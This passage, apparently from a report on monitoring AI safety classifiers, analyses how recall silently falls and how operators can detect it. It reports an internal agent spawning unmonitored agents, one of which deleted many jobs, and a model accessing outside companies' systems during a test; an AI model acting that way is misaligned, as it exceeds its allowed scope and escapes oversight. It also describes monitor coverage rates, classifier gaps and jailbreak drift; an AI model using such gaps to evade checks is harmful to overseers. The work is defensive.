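Recall on the English test set stays at 95% because it doesn't depend on the language mix. Adding other languages to the test set helps only if the operator measures recall for each language separately. A set with 10% of its harmful examples in other languages will still give an overall recall of 91.5% after the share in real traffic has risen to 30%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on African languages, found the highest scores in English and calls such results a "deceptive ceiling".

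With separate recall figures for each language, the operator could recalculate overall recall as traffic changed. It would still need to know what share of harmful requests, rather than all requests, are in other languages. Estimating that share from the harmful requests the classifier caught would give too low a figure. When 30% of harmful requests are in other languages, the classifier catches 665 in English and 180 in the others, so only 21% of those it catches are in other languages.

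### What platforms have found and must report

During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR, a consultancy that Meta asked to review its conduct, found in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and tended to leave up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR also thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, partly because its training labels repeated the mistakes of reviewers who didn't know the dialect well. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier.

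The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish figures that could reveal such gaps. Their regular content moderation reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools for each official language of the member states. But the Act doesn't define accuracy, and some definitions can hide the gaps.

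Suppose the invented service defined accuracy as the share of automated blocks that it doesn't reverse on appeal. If one in 100 wrongly blocked users appeals and wins, the service reverses 50 of its 5,945 daily blocks and reports an accuracy of 99.2%, although only 16% of the blocks are correct. If recall then falls to 80%, reported accuracy is still 99.1%. Reported accuracy would be higher for a language in which few users appeal, even if the classifier missed most of the harmful content in that language. To report recall, the service would need people who know each language to label a sample of the content that the classifier let through.

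## Can changes in the surrounding system disable a classifier unnoticed?

A classifier can lose recall even when users and attackers behave exactly as before, because it depends on other software. The system catches a harmful request only if the request reaches the classifier, the classifier returns a valid score, and the score is above the threshold. Overall recall is therefore a product:

recall = c × v × r

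Here c is the share of harmful requests that reach the classifier, v is the share of those that get a valid score, and r is the share of validly scored ones that the classifier flags. The formula assumes that the system lets a request through when it has no valid score. On the invented service, c and v have been 1 and r has been 0.95. If either c or v falls to 0.84, recall falls to about 80%, even though r has not changed. An operator who tests the classifier on its own measures only r.

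### A new main model under an old classifier

Some classifiers take an embedding as input instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that another language model produces to represent the text. As with an activation probe, the classifier's weights fit only one version of that model, so an update to the model can change the numbers for the same request and lower r.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a classifier can tolerate in its input embeddings. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and turned them into embeddings with two open Qwen models. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the embeddings and kept its weights fixed. Then they added random noise to the test embeddings, rescaled each one to a length of 1, and classified them again.

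Without noise, the classifier's AUC was between 85% and 90%. Noise below 0.01 on the scale used had little effect, but at about 0.02 the AUC fell to roughly 50%, no better than guessing, and more noise made no further difference. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its errors, and when its confidence was 0.9, it was right 56% of the time.

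The formula for a probe shows why confidence can outlast accuracy. If the noise e is added to the embedding a, the score becomes

σ(w · a + b + w · e)

Suppose w · a + b is 3 for a toxic comment, which gives a score of 0.95. If the noise contributes −6, the sum becomes −3 and the score falls to 0.05. The classifier now labels the comment harmless with the same confidence as it had labeled it toxic. Noise can reverse the sign of the sum without leaving it near zero, which would indicate low confidence.

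By Sahoo and colleagues' own formula, noise of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the 1 degree or so they describe. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tiny changes ruin a classifier.

They also report that the AUC fell to around 50% when they added the same vector to every embedding. This is surprising because such a change should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount, so their ranking, and therefore the AUC, should barely change. Someone should replicate the result before operators rely on it.

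All this drift was artificial. Updating a model changes its embeddings systematically rather than adding random noise, and might leave the directions that a classifier uses intact or scramble them completely. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail while its confidence stays fairly high, but not how often real updates cause this or how much they reduce accuracy. To find out, a researcher could run the same labelled texts through two successive versions of a model and score both sets of embeddings with the old classifier. An operator can do the same before switching versions. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update.

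They also suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify. At the largest drift, the classifier was confidently wrong on 42.1% of test items when it used the instruction-tuned model's embeddings, against 35.2% with the other model's. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the other had 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could also explain the result.

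Operators of the invented service would probably notice a collapse this complete. A classifier with an AUC of 50% flags harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate. If that rate were 10%, it would produce 100,000 flags a day instead of 5,945. If the rate were close to zero, there would be almost no flags. Average confidence would also drop by 12 points on the day of the update, which anyone plotting it would see. A smaller failure is harder to notice. If an update lowered recall to 80% and left the false positive rate unchanged, flags would fall by only 2.5%.

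### A hosted classifier that its provider replaces

Some operators send text to a moderation service that another company hosts. That company can replace the model without changing the service's address or reply format, so the operator's software keeps working and records no change.

Even a better model can lower recall. If the new version ranks requests more accurately but gives less extreme scores, some harmful requests will score below the operator's old threshold until someone adjusts it.

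The question "What is protein?" at first caused a hosted classifier to trigger a switch from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, but Claude Fable 5 later began to answer it. Outsiders saw this change but cannot easily tell whether Anthropic had changed the classifier or the classifier gave inconsistent answers.

Anthropic did announce the larger change in August, when it retrained the biology classifier. A company whose product was built on Fable 5 would have seen fallbacks drop sharply from one day to the next. If it had missed the announcement, it might have concluded that its users were asking about biology less often.

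An operator can detect such changes by sending the same fixed texts to the service every day and comparing the scores. If many scores change at once, the provider has probably changed something. This comparison needs no labels, but the operator does need them to find out whether recall rose or fell. Some of the texts should score near the threshold, because a small change may not affect the obvious cases.

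### An empty answer read as a safe one

If a reasoning model runs out of tokens before it answers, it returns an empty reply, which software may treat as a default score. This can happen when an operator who wants only a number such as 0.03 sets a low token limit to save time and money, because the limit may also cover the model's hidden reasoning.

In Leong's tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens. When Leong varied the limit for o3, half the scores on simple harmless prompts were valid at about 46 tokens (95% confidence interval 41 to 51). Harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix needed about 117 tokens (104 to 129) to reach the same rate. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an automatic search adds to a prompt to get it past a model's safeguards.

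At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would therefore score more than half of the harmless prompts but fewer than half of the harmful ones. An operator who tried this limit on ordinary requests might think it was high enough.

Leong's comparison doesn't show that harmful content itself needs more reasoning, because the harmful prompts also differed in length and had the suffix, and either could have made o3 use more tokens. Testing harmless prompts of the same length, with and without the suffix, would help separate these causes. He measured the two curves only on o3, with one scoring prompt, and says it is untested whether the numbers apply elsewhere. Newer models may need more or fewer tokens.

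The damage depends on the default score, which the software records when the classifier's reply is empty. Suppose the invented service used a reasoning model as its classifier, 16% of harmful requests got empty replies, and the default were 0. The service would miss 202 harmful requests a day instead of 50, and flags would fall by only 152. If the default were 1, the system would block every request with an empty reply. The operator would find the fault much sooner because wrongly blocked users would complain. However, a brief outage of the classifier would also block everyone.

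Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure instead of a safe result. The software can record the score as missing and count these cases, which requires no labels. On the invented service, the count would rise from zero to at least 160 a day. If an operator keeps this count, recall lost to token limits is among the easiest kinds of loss to detect.

### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

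From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have stopped even a less capable attacker.

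The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged left no alert in the records and never reached a reviewer.

This was a failure of coverage (c was zero for this traffic), not distribution shift. The classifiers had not become less accurate, so a test on labelled examples would have given the usual result throughout.

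The gap caused no drop in flags, either, because it had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. The only clue was that the platforms produced no flags. Anthropic's later cascade flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, and even a rate a hundred times lower would have produced 665. Counting flags separately for each source of traffic would have shown zero from these platforms for eleven months.

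Sending a request with a known answer through the platform itself, as a contractor would, could also have revealed the gap. Some contractors were asking for harmful content as part of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but this evidently didn't expose the problem, perhaps because they were testing the model and didn't expect a classifier to intervene.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the gap after publishing its previous Risk Report in February. It then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

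| Source of the transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other contractor work | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short.

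The review is good evidence against widespread misuse, and Anthropic could carry it out only because it still had the transcripts. But it would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to mark, and the published accounts include no estimate of how many that might be. The review was also weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The attacker's harmful questions would have looked like ordinary work, and staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

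The argument about short conversations is also open to dispute. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a single exchange could help an attacker substantially if it solved the one problem holding them up. Long conversations may still be more dangerous on average.

Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed then from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

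Anthropic has already disclosed several related failures. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. In another case, which thezvi quotes from the August report, misconfigured filters failed to remove certain transcripts from the training data for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this while investigating a recent model's behaviour.

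Coverage can also be low by design. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic checks some of its internal AI use with a monitor that reads both prompts and answers. For common coding agents, the monitor reads 25% of the tool calls that could have a serious effect. For most other internal traffic that involves tools, it reads 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor has a one in 500 chance of reading any single dangerous action, and an even chance of reading at least one out of about 350. Anthropic can allow for these rates because it chose them, but it could not allow for the gap on the feedback platforms.

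Anthropic did not monitor some internal AI use. In one case, which it also did not log, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It learned of the agents only from the deletions.

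## How long does offline evaluation take to notice?

In an offline evaluation, an operator runs the classifier on requests that people have labelled and counts how many it gets right. This measures recall directly, but it takes time, and the classifier keeps missing requests in the meantime. Leong writes that periodic evaluation may find a loss of accuracy "only after days or weeks". He gives no measurement to support this, and similar claims about other kinds of classifier often lack one too. An operator can still estimate the delay by adding up its parts.

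### The parts of the delay

Detection delay has five parts:

- waiting for the next evaluation to start
- collecting a sample of requests
- labelling them
- gathering more, if the sample has too few harmful requests to tell a real loss from chance
- agreeing that the loss is real and deciding to act

Suppose the invented service evaluates its classifier once a month and labelling takes seven days. A loss can begin on any day of the month, so the wait for the next evaluation averages 15 days and the mean delay is 22 days. At 150 extra misses a day, the classifier misses about 3,300 extra harmful requests before anyone sees the result. If the loss begins the day after an evaluation, the delay is close to 37 days, with about 5,500 extra misses. The other three parts of the delay would add to these figures.

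| Evaluation | Labelling time | Mean delay | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 7 days | 22 days | 3,300 |
| Weekly | 7 days | 10.5 days | 1,575 |
| Daily | 7 days | 7.5 days | 1,125 |
| Monthly | 1 day | 16 days | 2,400 |
| Daily | 1 day | 1.5 days | 225 |

These figures assume that each evaluation uses traffic from the day it starts. If the operator samples from the whole past month, a loss that began ten days ago affects only a third of the sample. Measured recall is 90%, although current recall is only 80%. The operator may well attribute the measured drop to chance and wait another month.

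Labels that arrive early can also mislead. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the delay doesn't depend on the classifier's decision or the correct label, an estimate from the labels received so far is only out of date. Otherwise, the estimate can be biased. Suppose a sample contains 60 obviously harmful requests, of which the classifier caught 57, and 40 disguised ones, of which it caught 23. If reviewers label the obvious ones on the first day and send the rest to an expert, estimated recall is 95% until the expert's labels arrive, and then it falls to 80%.

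### A test set that never changes

Labels are expensive, so operators often reuse the same test set, which, as explained earlier, can't reveal a shift toward requests it doesn't contain.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a jailbreak detector on the first month, and tested it on the later months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. An operator who kept testing it only on jailbreaks from the start of that period would still have seen a miss rate of about 0.2%.

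A detector in a real service may not decline at this speed. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website, and the team sampled them according to how many votes users had given them. The team also assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector.

Retraining can sometimes repair a loss like this before anyone notices it. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own decisions, its miss rate was 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly. Piet and colleagues warn that this retraining fails on completely new kinds of attack, the ones an operator would most want an evaluation to find.

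With a fixed test set, the delay ends only when someone adds examples of the new kind. If the invented service ran its test every month but refreshed the examples once a year, the monthly tests between refreshes would not shorten the delay. The mean delay would be about 190 days, including a week of labelling, and the extra misses would come to about 28,400.

Old examples can hide the loss even after the operator refreshes the test set. Suppose the operator adds 100 newly collected harmful requests to 900 old ones. If the classifier catches 95% of the old requests and 80% of the new ones, overall recall is 93.5%. The operator should therefore report recall on the new requests separately. The new requests must also include some that the classifier passed, because a set made up only of flagged requests contains no misses.

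### Waiting for rare events

People can find misses by reading a random sample of the requests that the classifier passed. If they read 1,000 a day on the invented service, they find an average of one miss every 20 days before the fall in recall and one every five days after it, as calculated earlier.

The operator can't raise the alarm at every find, because that would produce a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing had changed. It needs to know how many finds would be surprising. When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

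P(k finds) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of finds. Over 27 days, λ is 1.35 if recall is still 95% and 5.4 if it has fallen to 80%. With recall at 95%, the chance of four or more finds is 4.8%, so an operator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would raise the alarm at four finds. With recall at 80%, the chance of reaching four is 79%.

| Days of audits | Expected finds, recall 95% | Expected finds, recall 80% | Finds needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 80% recall |
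|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2 | 41% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3 | 53% |
| 27 | 1.35 | 5.4 | 4 | 79% |
| 34 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 5 | 81% |
| 60 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 95% |

Audits therefore need to run for about a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, even if they start on the day it happens. In those 27 days, the classifier misses 5,400 harmful requests, and reviewers find about five of them. If labelling takes another seven days, the delay is 34 days, and the classifier misses 5,100 more harmful requests in that time than it would have without the fall.

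A 5% risk of a false alarm is rather high for a test that the operator repeats. An operator that started a new 27-day test as soon as the last one ended would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the risk to 1% per test would raise the time needed for an 80% chance of detection to 46 days.

Almost all of this work goes into finding harmful requests. A random sample of 27 harmful requests from live traffic would be enough to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 95%. The operator could raise the alarm if the classifier missed four or more, which would happen 82% of the time at 80% recall and 4% of the time at 95%. But only one request in 1,000 is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 27,000 requests to find 27 harmful ones, which is 27 days of audits. Better sampling, discussed later, can reduce the number they have to read.

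Reviewers' mistakes could make the audit nearly useless. If they wrongly marked one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they would report about one false find a day, 20 times the number of real ones before the fall. The operator would have to distinguish an average of 1.05 finds a day from 1.2, which would take about 300 days. Meta says it may have two people review each item in its samples, with a third to settle disagreements. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of three would wrongly mark only about three harmless requests in a million, but an ambiguous request is likely to mislead several reviewers in the same way.

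Finding more misses doesn't always mean that recall has fallen. If harmful requests quadrupled while recall stayed at 95%, the classifier would miss as many as if recall had dropped to 80% with no surge. But the surge would raise total flags by nearly half, so the operator could tell the two cases apart.

Facebook faced a similar problem at a much larger scale. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company estimated the amount of harmful content that its classifiers had left up. It could collect only about 1,000 new labels a day for each group of policies, and for some of them only one item in 10,000 to one in 100,000 broke the rules. On many days, reviewers found no violations, even though staff had chosen the items carefully rather than at random.

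The team therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels, the longest period that Facebook's experts thought would still let them notice a major change. For rare violations, the company reported an upper limit, which can be far above the true figure. If a random sample of 30,000 items contained no violations, the 97.5% upper limit would still be about 12 in 100,000, and an operator couldn't tell whether the true rate was 1 in 100,000 or 10 in 100,000.

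### How long labels take

Some of the best measurements of how long labels take to arrive come from card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) used records from a real fraud detection system to measure the time between the first fraud on a card and the card being blocked. 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, though cardholders sometimes report a fraudulent payment weeks later.

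Other figures for fraud are less well supported. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts the delay at weeks to months but includes no measurement. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, says that payment companies commonly observe transactions for 120 days or more before judging a model. He adds that strict checks on software changes create a further delay, and that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. He also simulated delays of 30 to 180 days, but he chose those values, so they aren't evidence of how long labels take to arrive.

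The delays are probably even longer for an AI service than those measured. A cardholder who notices an unfamiliar payment has a reason to report it, and that report gives the bank a label. But a chatbot user who wanted a harmful answer is unlikely to report it, so the operator may never get a label unless it pays a reviewer to look at that request.

Social media companies do pay reviewers, but labeling still takes time. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Human reviewers took days to weeks to label a sample, and the company made its estimates only monthly or quarterly. A study that relied on human reviewers alone could take weeks to gather enough data for a statistically significant result.

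Pinterest now has a language model label the samples within 24 hours and makes a new estimate every day. The system alerts staff when the estimate changes by more than a set amount in a week. People still check some of the model's labels, and the company regularly renews the human-labelled examples it uses to test the model. The estimate doesn't measure recall, because it also rises when users post more prohibited content. Still, Pinterest's system shows that a large platform can evaluate more often and label samples faster, provided the model's labels are good enough.

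### How often companies evaluate

AI developers publish little about how often they test classifiers on recent traffic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it expects to publish such reports every three to six months. It also describes regular tests in which it sends identical prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checks that the classifiers block the same prompts on all three. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it "regularly" updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. It gives no interval for either the tests or the updates.

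Tests with identical prompts can reveal that a classifier has stopped working on one platform, but they miss the same problems as any other fixed test set, and they help only on the platforms they cover. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms was still open when the company described these tests.

A company may evaluate its classifiers far more often than it publishes the results. Meta published its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* quarterly, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a move to reports every six months. But Facebook was already updating its internal estimates daily in 2020. Outsiders may therefore have to wait months to learn of a problem that the company could find much sooner.

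### Losses that took months to find or fix

Outsiders sometimes notice a failure first. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory checked Twitter with PhotoDNA, which compares images with a database of known child sexual abuse images. They found more than 40 matches in about 100,000 tweets between March 12 and May 20, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). The observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls this an apparent regression in Twitter's safeguards.

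Neither account gives a start date for the regression, so the detection delay is unknown. PhotoDNA matches known images rather than judging new ones, so its failures are much easier to test for than a safety classifier's. Twitter could have run the same check itself without waiting for new labels.

Storing records speeds up detection only if someone examines them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, in a review of about 481 million transcripts. The cause was a test environment with an internet connection it shouldn't have had, and no safety classifier had failed. But a classifier's misses can also go unnoticed in logs for months.

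In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed but couldn't find the cause, according to The Verge's account of an internal report, which the AI Incident Database excerpts. The ranking system should have demoted posts from repeat offenders that outside fact-checkers had reviewed. It promoted them instead, and views of misinformation rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept coming back until the engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

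News reports, including *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), describe this as a six-month failure, though October to March 11 is closer to five. Gizmodo reports that the bug dated back to 2019 but only began to cause problems in late 2021. Meta told The Verge that it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics.

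Fact-checkers had already reviewed many of the affected posts, so Facebook could see that something was wrong without waiting for labels. Most of the delay after October came from searching for the cause. If the invented service detected its loss of recall immediately but took 150 days to find and fix the fault, it would still miss an extra 22,500 harmful requests.

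## Can accuracy be estimated without any labels?

Because labels take so long to arrive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled traffic. These methods use old labelled examples but need no labels for current requests. None of them can work in general, because the same unlabelled traffic is compatible with many levels of recall.

### One equation, three unknowns

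The formula for the flag rate can be rearranged to give prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The operator can observe only one of these four quantities, the flag rate. Suppose the invented service's flags fall from 5,945 to 5,795 a day because recall has fallen to 80%, but the operator still assumes a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The formula gives (0.005795 − 0.005) / (0.95 − 0.005) = 0.000841, or 841 harmful requests a day, so the operator wrongly concludes that harmful traffic has dropped by 16%.

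Many other combinations produce the same number of flags:

| Harmful requests per day | Recall | False positive rate | Flags per day | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 841 | 95% | 0.5% | 5,795 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.485% | 5,795 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.5% | 5,795 | 200 |
| 1,606 | 50% | 0.5% | 5,795 | 803 |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that working out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy requires assumptions that fix P(y | x), the probability that each current input is harmful, even with complete knowledge of the old labelled traffic and the current inputs. Anyone who knew these probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier. No estimation method therefore works for every kind of shift.

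They also give an example in which two kinds of shift produce identical inputs but different error rates. Suppose the invented service's flags rise from 5,945 to 6,890 a day. If only prevalence has changed, harmful requests have doubled to 2,000 and the classifier misses 100 of them. The mix of topics may instead have changed so that more requests look suspicious, while a flagged request is still harmful 16% of the time and a passed one is harmful as rarely as before. Then about 1,101 flags are correct and the classifier still misses only 50 harmful requests. An operator has to assume one explanation or the other before estimating accuracy without labels.

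### Assuming that only prevalence has changed

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, assume a prior probability shift, in which only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change. With two classes, their method, black-box shift estimation, amounts to three steps:

1. Measure recall and the false positive rate on labelled examples.
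2. Measure the flag rate on current traffic.
3. Solve the equation above for prevalence.

The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags harmful and harmless requests at different rates. If it flagged both at the same rate, the overall flag rate would not change with the share of requests that are harmful.

This method is useful when abuse surges. If harmful requests triple, the invented service's flags rise to 7,835 a day, and the formula correctly gives 3,000 harmful requests. But the method can't detect a fall in recall, because it assumes recall is still the 95% measured in the old test.

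When harm is rare, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the invented service's true false positive rate were 0.51% instead of 0.5%, the operator would overestimate prevalence by about 11%. Measuring that rate to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.9 million labelled harmless requests.

Small errors matter much less where harm is common. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, to estimate what share of comments on news topics were toxic on three platforms in 2022. The estimates were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The paper treats choosing what to assume is stable as a separate step, because a wrong choice can make the final estimate wrong. Its method needs labels for a sample of comments, and it estimates how common toxicity is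 rather than how much of it the classifier misses.

### Assuming that confidence still tracks error

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It assumes that the relationship between a classifier's confidence and its errors stays the same on new data, so a less confident classifier is also wrong more often. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 labelled requests wrong. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that 50 of those requests fall below it. If 120 of 1,000 new, unlabelled requests fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate on the new requests is 12%.

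1. Sort the 1,000 decisions by confidence and find the level that 50 of them fall below, say 0.70.
2. Run the classifier on 1,000 new requests without labels.
3. Count the decisions with a confidence below 0.70. If there are 120, the estimated error rate is 12%.

The 50 least confident decisions can include correct ones, as long as the number of low-confidence decisions matches the number of errors on both the old data and the new.

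The method was often accurate in tests. The table shows how far off three methods' accuracy estimates were on average, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Average confidence uses the classifier's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The last method trains two copies of a model and uses the share of items on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

| New data | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies |
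|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from newer versions of ImageNet | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Online comments, classified by toxicity | 7.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Living things, familiar varieties | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new varieties | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |

ATC's average error was 7.1 points on the toxicity data, which is the closest to a safety classifier's work. On the invented service, the fall in recall lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, far less than that error. An operator could estimate misses directly by applying ATC only to the requests the classifier passed, but only 50 of those 994,055 requests are harmful. The threshold would have to separate the least confident 0.005% from the rest, and placing it would take a very large labelled sample.

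ATC fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. The simple classifier described earlier gave a harmful request in cooking terms a score of 0.000006, and ATC would count that near-certain "safe" as a correct decision. If attackers replaced their borderline requests with disguised ones like this, estimated accuracy would rise while recall fell. In a simplified model from Garg and colleagues, where the classifier relies partly on a misleading cue, ATC can also overestimate accuracy if the clearest examples of each class disappear from the new data.

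A classifier's internal state may contain better evidence of its mistakes than its confidence does. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train small probes on this state to estimate the probability that each decision is wrong under the operator's policy. They use separate probes for passed and flagged items because the possible errors differ, with harmful content missed in the first case and harmless content blocked in the second. Averaging the first probe's estimates over all passed items estimates the share of them that is harmful.

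When the probes could use only the classifier's confidence score, they found 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the harmful items the classifier had missed. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier had passed those items confidently, so its scores contained little sign of error.

The averages are right only if the probes' estimates are calibrated to current traffic. If the estimates were 0.1 percentage points too high on the invented service, they would add 994 nonexistent misses a day to the 50 real ones. Sandoval and Topcu partly avoid this by counting suspicious items and comparing the count with one from an earlier period, so that a constant error cancels out.

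They tested this monitor on Llama Guard 3. To traffic drawn from a public dataset, they added items from a category of harm that wasn't in the probes' training data, and raised the share of these items from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. The new items made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when the alarm was raised. In 90 runs without new items, the monitor raised false alarms in 14.

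On the invented service, 11.5% of traffic would be 115,000 requests a day, but the fall in recall involves only 150. The monitor might detect smaller shares on a busy service, where it would have far more data than in the experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how small.

In another test, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, and updated the probes and the comparison period after each successful repair. Two of the later categories, fraud and material harm, raised no alarm. In this system, people label current items only after an alarm, so the researchers had no labels to show whether these two categories had reduced accuracy.

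### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Different models can fit the same training examples. If they disagree about a new request, at least one of them is wrong, so a rise in disagreement may indicate a loss of accuracy. One method estimates accuracy by training two copies of a model and comparing their answers, but its estimate on the toxicity data was off by 16.7 points. Copies trained on the same examples can make the same mistakes, which the comparison doesn't detect.

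*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that searches for the largest disagreement. It tests whether accuracy has fallen but doesn't estimate by how much.

1. Train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. The average is the classifier's normal prediction, and each random draw from the range acts as an alternative model.
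2. Take a batch of familiar inputs, draw many alternatives, and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the normal prediction. Repeat this on many batches to learn how high the rate gets by chance.
3. Do the same with a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the result is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

Suppose that in nine out of ten familiar batches of 50 inputs, no alternative disagrees on more than six. If an alternative disagrees on 11 inputs in a new batch, the monitor raises an alarm.

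The team proves that an idealised version of D3M works under certain conditions. The right label for any given input must not change, so a revised policy breaks the guarantee. Disagreement must also rise far enough to be evidence of lost accuracy, by at least

2(κ + ε)

where κ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is the classifier's error rate on the old data. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by 30 percentage points.

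D3M also fails, however many inputs it receives, when the alternatives already disagree with the classifier as much on the old data as on the new data. It then raises an alarm about a real loss of accuracy about as rarely as it would by chance. Training the classifier better makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives then fit the old data.

The table shows how often D3M detected a known loss of accuracy while keeping false alarms on familiar data below 10%:

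| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newer collection of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
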